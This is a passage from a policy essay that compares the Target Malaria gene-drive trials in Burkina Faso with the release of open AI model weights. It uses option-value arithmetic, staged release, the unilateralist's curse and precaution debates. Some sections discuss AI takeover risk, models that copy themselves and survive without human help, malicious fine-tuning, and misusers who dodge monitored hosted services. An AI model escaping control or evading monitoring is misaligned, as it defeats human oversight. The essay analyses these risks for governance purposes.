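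The plan was to begin with sterile males that had no gene drive. The national biosafety agency approved this in 2018, and critics objected. GMWatch, a campaign group, published the argument that it was unethical to run an experiment that carried risks and had no benefit for malaria control. Moloo (2018) argued that the project did not meet the terms of an agreement reached at an international conference that year, which called for the free, prior and informed consent of communities that a gene drive release might affect. She also pointed out that Target Malaria employees had sat on the negotiating teams of at least two African countries. Governments at the conference had rejected a proposed moratorium on gene drive releases.

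Target Malaria released the sterile males in 2019 and found, according to Gene Drive Network, that they were less fit and spread less far than unmodified males. The finding supports Kyrou and colleagues' caution about relying on cage results.

The next step was a "male bias" strain, again without a drive, whose offspring are almost all male. Target Malaria reports that it had permits from the biosafety and environmental agencies, the approval of an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages. On 11 August 2025 it released about 16,000 of these males in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later, police searched the institute and sealed its laboratories, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *Science*). On 22 August the government announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country.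 IRSS scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

Accounts differ on why the project ended. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that a coalition of local groups that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames a disinformation campaign coordinated from Russia, along with anti-Western feeling and local activists. Even if disinformation played a large part, the government had the authority to stop the work, and four sets of approvals did not give the project lasting political support.

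The government could also still act on its decision. Without a drive, modified mosquitoes that survived the spraying would pass their trait to fewer and fewer descendants. If they had carried a drive that did not reduce their fitness, killing 99% of the carriers would have delayed the spread by only about seven generations. By then, the drive could also have spread to a country that had never been asked about the release.

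As of late 2026, the suspension has lasted more than a year. Gene Drive Network lists the institutes in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Mali as former partners of Target Malaria. The consortium continues contained laboratory work in Uganda, where it plans no environmental release. Scientists in Tanzania have developed mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and could be combined with a gene drive, but these are also still in containment. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California group.

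### The deaths that delay may cost

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, by WHO's estimate, and about 95% of the burden falls on Africa. Suppose a gene drive has an even chance of working and, if it works, would prevent 20% of malaria deaths there. Each year of delay would then mean about 58,000 additional deaths in expectation. These inputs are only illustrative, and the drive's benefits would build up gradually. But on almost any assumptions that make the research worth doing, a long delay does serious harm, and Think Global Health is right that people in public debate often describe the risks of acting more vividly than the risks of doing nothing.

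New tools are also needed. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and global funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion against a target of $9.3 billion. A gene drive would keep working in places that health workers rarely reach with nets or medicine. But no drive has worked outside a cage, so for gene drives Rosen goes too far in *Mosquitoes are a choice* by arguing that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and people only have to be brave enough to use it.

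Critics can reply that money spent on gene drives might save more lives through existing methods. Burkina Faso offers some support for this. Reported malaria cases there fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, and reported deaths fell by 44% to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). WHO's estimates of deaths are far higher, at about 16,000 in 2023, and one year's improvement may not last. Still, a drive adds less as existing control improves. A drive against *Anopheles gambiae* would also do little where other species spread most of the malaria.

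Think Global Health proposes that independent consortia led by African institutions run the trials under national authorities, while developers supply the mosquitoes and the data. The developer would no longer be the sponsor, advocate and judge of its own product. OpenAI held much the same roles when it released gpt-oss.

### What carries over to published weights

After release, mosquitoes would keep passing on a gene drive, and people keep copying model weights, even if the developer no longer approves. Releasing an anti-drive (a second drive designed to counter the first) or a safer new model can only limit the damage.

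A trial of mosquitoes without a gene drive can't show how the drive would spread. Similarly, hosting a model before releasing its weights, as in a staged release, can't show what people will do with the weights. Small tests also miss rare events, such as a resistant gene that arises only among millions of wild mosquitoes, or an attack on a model that only one of many outside teams finds.

A gene drive spreads without human help, whereas a model does nothing until somebody downloads and runs it. But a drive affects only one group of closely related mosquitoes, in a known way, so Connolly and colleagues could at least try to list every pathway to harm. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to do the same.

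The most important difference is that nobody redesigns a drive after its release to do harm. Mutations can change it, and one of the 46 pathways concerns stray cuts that make mosquitoes hardier or better at spreading disease. But mutations are random, and natural selection favours mosquitoes that escape a suppression drive, so most lasting changes should weaken it. Somebody who wanted a harmful drive would have to build one in a laboratory, and catching the released mosquitoes would help little. By contrast, people who fine-tune a model for harm start from the published weights and keep the versions that work.

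A developer of open weights can borrow the pathway method only in part, because an attacker can make unlikely events happen on purpose. If a mosquito pathway needs four unlikely events, good evidence against one of them is enough to set the pathway aside. For open weights, the developer would have to show that nobody with the assumed budget could cause that event.

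## Whether to publish now or wait

A developer that has tested a model as well as it can may still not know whether the weights are safe to publish. It can publish anyway, give up on publishing, or wait and learn more before deciding. In the 1970s economists worked out how to value the option to wait, and their result applies to any irreversible choice.

### What an irreversible choice has to beat

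Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that an owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development can't be undone, but an owner who preserves the land in the first period can still develop it in the second. If the owner will learn more about the land's value between the two periods, developing it in the first is justified only if that is better than both waiting to decide and preserving the land forever.

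Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The paper uses the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris.

The OECD guide *Quasi-option value* shows why it can be worth waiting, using the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic material. Preserving the forest will turn out to be worth either 320 or 60, and clearing it after waiting one period is worth 140. An owner who has to commit today can only compare averages, but one who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't.

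Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to wait and learn:

quasi-option value = value of waiting − the larger of (value of acting now, value of never acting)

Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that a decision-maker who will know no more next year gains nothing by postponing. Irreversibility alone doesn't rule out acting now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher treated the lost option as a cost to weigh against the benefits, like any other cost.

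### One release over two periods

Suppose that a published model would bring 100 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that it makes some grave harm possible, which would cost 3,000. Publishing now is worth

2 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = 200 − 150 = 50.

Never publishing is worth zero, so a simple comparison favours publishing.

Now suppose that the developer can spend the first period on a test that always gives the right answer. It loses the first 100 and then publishes only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth

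0.95 × 100 = 95.

Waiting is worth 45 more than publishing now, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Publishing now is still better than never publishing, but the relevant comparison is now with waiting.

Real tests miss things. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and assume that it never flags a safe one. A dangerous model that gets through brings 100 in the second period and costs 3,000, a net loss of 2,900. Waiting is then worth

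95 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 2,900 = 95 − 145 × (1 − d).

This is more than 50 only if 145 × (1 − d) is less than 45, so the test has to catch at least 69% of dangerous models.

| Dangerous models caught | Value of waiting, then publishing if the test finds nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | Wait |
| 80% | 66 | Wait |
| 69% | 50 | About equal |
| 50% | 22.5 | Publish now |
| 20% | −21 | Publish now |

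In the last row, a developer that waited and then trusted the test would do worse than one that never published, because it would lose half the benefit and still face most of the risk.

False alarms also make waiting less attractive, but if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, waiting remains the better choice as long as the test wrongly flags fewer than about 32% of safe ones.

The answer also depends on the 5% chance of grave harm, which in practice would be a guess. Publishing now is better than never publishing if that chance is below 6.7%, but better than waiting for a perfect test only if it is below 3.4%. Between those two figures, a developer that considered only publishing now or never would publish too early.

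Evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice is thin and mixed. OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forest correctly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. For AI, estimates of harm and benefit are so rough that improving them may well matter more than refining the theory of when to wait.

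The example also assumes that waiting means losing only the first period's benefits. The OECD warns that this assumption can fail for climate policy, where damage builds up while governments wait for better science. It can also fail for a gene drive that might prevent malaria deaths, and for an AI model that defenders need to fix software before attackers find the flaws.

### If a rival will publish an equal model anyway

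A developer may expect a rival to publish an equally capable model whether or not it releases its own. If the rival does, the developer's release adds less benefit and less harm, because users and attackers both have an alternative.

Suppose the developer's own release still adds a share b of the benefit and a share l of the expected loss. Publishing now is then worth 200b − 150l, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 95b. If both shares fall to a tenth, publishing is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9.5. Waiting is still better, but only by 4.5, so the decision hardly matters.

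The ranking changes only if the loss shrinks more than the benefit. Publishing now wins when l is less than 70% of b.

| Benefit still added (b) | Loss still added (l) | Publish now | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 95 |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 70 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 50% | −35 | 19 |

The third row could describe a release that mostly helps defenders who would struggle to use the rival's model, while skilled attackers would switch to it. The last row could describe a model that is much easier to run than its rival, a difference that matters most to unskilled attackers.

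Commey compared four policies in a more detailed model of this kind: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. But these shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The model shows which facts a developer would need to know, but nobody has measured most of them.

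"Someone else will publish" is also a forecast, and developers can make it come true by acting on it. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, neither has had to show that its model is safe. A rival's release also gives the developer a reason to wait, because if the models are equal, it loses little by holding back its own weights while it watches what people do with the rival's.

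### Staged release as a way to learn

Staged release puts the irreversible step last so that the developer can learn from the earlier ones, much as an operator can keep nuclear waste retrievable before closing a repository. Thinking Machines describes several forms of access that a developer can offer before it publishes the weights:

- Trusted defenders use the hosted model early, to find weaknesses and fix their systems.
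- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build better defences. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings.
- The public uses the hosted model while the developer monitors for misuse.

Hosted fine-tuning lets people do more harm than ordinary hosted access does, but less than published weights would, because the provider keeps control. Thinking Machines says that a staged release need not end in publication. It has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to measure whether society is ready, or what should make a developer stop, so outsiders can't yet tell whether a developer is staging a release or just delaying it.

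Developers have waited very different lengths of time before publishing a model's weights. According to Commey, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after 11 days of hosted access, and OpenAI published gpt-oss the same day it announced the model.

A head start for defenders works only if they finish putting protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are public. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

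μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table uses Commey's example values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, which mean that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about thirteen. These values are assumptions, and neither GPT-2 nor Kimi K3 was a test of this formula.

| Head start | Chance that a defender is ready in time |
|---|---|
| 11 days, as for Kimi K3 | 7% |
| 264 days, as for GPT-2 | 66% |
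| One year | 70% |
| No end date | 72% |

Waiting longer than a year adds very little here. If defenders are slow and attackers quick, waiting hardly helps. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the chance never rises above 11%, however long the developer waits.

### What hosted access can't reveal

The hosted stages also provide little evidence about some of the uses that matter most. People who want to go unnoticed have good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, so a provider that sees little misuse can't tell whether few people want to misuse the model or those who do are waiting. The guardrails may also stop an attempt before anyone learns whether the model could have completed the task.

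In the two-period example, a hosted stage that exposed only 30% of dangerous models would not be worth the delay. Suppose that the developer also uses the time for malicious fine-tuning, and that this catches 60%. If the two methods miss different things at random, together they catch

1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%,

just enough to justify waiting. But a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of would probably get past both.

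Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can gather without acting from information they can get only by acting. Biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can get the information only by acting, there is a stronger case for acting on a small scale, as long as that is enough to provide the information.

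It's hard to release model weights on a small scale, because one public download is enough for people to copy the model everywhere. The closest thing to a small trial is to publish the weights of a weaker model first and watch what people do with them. Thinking Machines proposes something like this, with each release informing the next. The method works best if abilities grow in small steps, because a model that can suddenly do something new may attract users and attackers that the weaker one didn't.

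### Errors across developers and releases

So far the decision has belonged to one developer. When several developers hold similar models, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose that an action would do harm on balance, that each of N people judges it independently, and that each has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

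1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one example, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does so wrongly is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, because the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides for everyone.

When any developer can release a model alone, one proposed remedy is for each to be more reluctant than its own estimate suggests. A developer could ask whether it would still publish if it learned that every other developer with such a model had decided to withhold it. It could also share its evidence with the others, or follow the verdict of a vote or an institution. When everyone has a veto, the problem is instead that good releases may be blocked. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of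 wrongly blocking a good release, at least one will block it 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

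Many of those past actions gave people information or ideas that others could argue with afterwards. That possibility seems less reassuring when an AI model helps someone make a weapon. AI developers also differ from the actors in the theoretical model in two ways. They earn money or attention by publishing, which adds to the pressure to publish, and they often use similar tests, so their mistakes are not independent. Shared tests make it less likely that one developer alone goes wrong, but more likely that all of them do.

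Mistakes build up over time because published weights stay in circulation. A developer that wrongly judges a model safe in 5% of its releases has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 releases. To keep that chance below 10%, it would have to be wrong in no more than about 0.5% of its releases.

Twenty releases may still be worthwhile despite the accumulated risk. If each is worth 50 on average, as in the example, 20 are worth 1,000 on average, including the occasional loss of 3,000. The accumulated risk matters when one mistake could be too large to make up for, or when the developer has promised to keep the total risk below a limit.

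### Deaths that some would accept for openness

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities, but still thinks that, up to a point, they might do more good than harm.

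Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt uses COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as the model and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would mean an average of 30,000 additional deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3%, or deadlier pandemics, so a reader who accepts the reasoning could still easily arrive at a figure several times higher or lower.

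Greenblatt weighs these deaths against the danger that far more powerful AI systems escape human control, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models let safety researchers outside the companies study how such systems work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt expects later AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, about 1.6 billion people. Lowering that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would offset one year's 100,000 deaths.

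By this comparison, a very small reduction in the later danger would be enough to justify openness, but an equally small increase would count against it. Open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. If that raised the later danger by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm from openness. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the argument depends on a judgement about whether openness helps or hurts on balance.

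Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, and calls them a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, makes the decision. Greenblatt also asks publishers to remove virology from the training data and to press for better DNA screening. The conclusion would reverse once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they could greatly speed up weapons research. It would also be weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, which would provide much of the benefit without the deaths.

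### When restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights can make people less safe. Few countries have the chips to train advanced models, and a 2024 study that Gomes cites found only 39 with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offered AI chips. If countries without these chips can't download models, they have to depend on foreign companies or find unofficial routes. Use then moves to places where nobody can check it.

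The evidence for this shift is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither concerns withheld weights. Those are harder to get than a chip or a chatbot account, because somebody has to steal them or train an equally capable model.

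Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips rather than defending unrestricted openness. The safeguards could record or limit what people run, and an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee them. This could in principle restore some control after release, but it would do little about the ordinary chips that people already own, as Gomes acknowledges.

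An August 2026 open letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) adds that closed models are not safe just because they are closed. Intruders can breach them, they can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hidden failures are a good argument for openness, since publishing the weights helps outsiders find them. Breaches are a weaker argument. A breach is dangerous mainly because it gives the weights to people who shouldn't have them, and publishing the weights makes them available to those people too.

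### Who has to prove what

These disagreements are partly about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. The precautionary principle is one answer. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

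Sunstein (2008) objects in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "irreversible" is poorly defined. Time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in a sense. Users who go without a useful model this year cannot recover that year, so a principle that forbids all irreversible losses would forbid both publishing and waiting.

Quasi-option value suggests a narrower meaning that avoids this problem. A developer that waits loses some benefits but can still publish next month if the evidence improves, whereas one that publishes can't similarly reverse its decision if the evidence worsens. This is a reason to ask more of the developer that publishes, but only while there is more to learn and the delay does no comparable harm.

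*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It warns that keeping open models behind closed ones would leave everybody renting essential technology from a handful of companies. Part of its case was that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was made a year before GLM-5.3 and would be harder to defend for hacking now.

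In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want credible evidence of safety before a release, so their default is to wait. They complain that developers alone decide whether to publish, and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for the most sensitive uses. They also warn that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models, which gives supporters of openness their own reason to want a standard.

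The two sides are closer on procedure than on principle. AI Frontiers would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons before they publish. These steps make up most of a safety case. The two sides still disagree about whether a poor result should stop the release.

The larger the possible loss, the stronger the proof of safety has to be. In the two-period example, with a perfect test one period away, a developer should publish now only if it is at least 96.6% sure that the model is safe. If the possible loss were 300,000 instead of 3,000, the threshold would be about 99.97%. Past releases without a disaster can't provide that much confidence. To show from them alone that the risk is below 3.4%, with the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 86 comparable models that had caused no disaster,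 or about 9,000 to meet the threshold for the larger loss. A model with new abilities has no comparable predecessors, so the confidence has to come from evidence about the model itself and from a wide safety margin.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. A rule requiring all four would have stopped nearly every release in that period, including many models that were probably too weak to be dangerous. It would make more sense to start by requiring strong proof of safety only from models that reach a new level of dangerous ability.

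An August 2026 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews mean little unless governments ban the models that fail them, including open-weight ones. A national ban does little to stop attackers abroad once a model is public. Bans imposed before publication only have to bind developers, which governments can find and penalize, but they have to cover every developer that can build such a model, in every country where one works.
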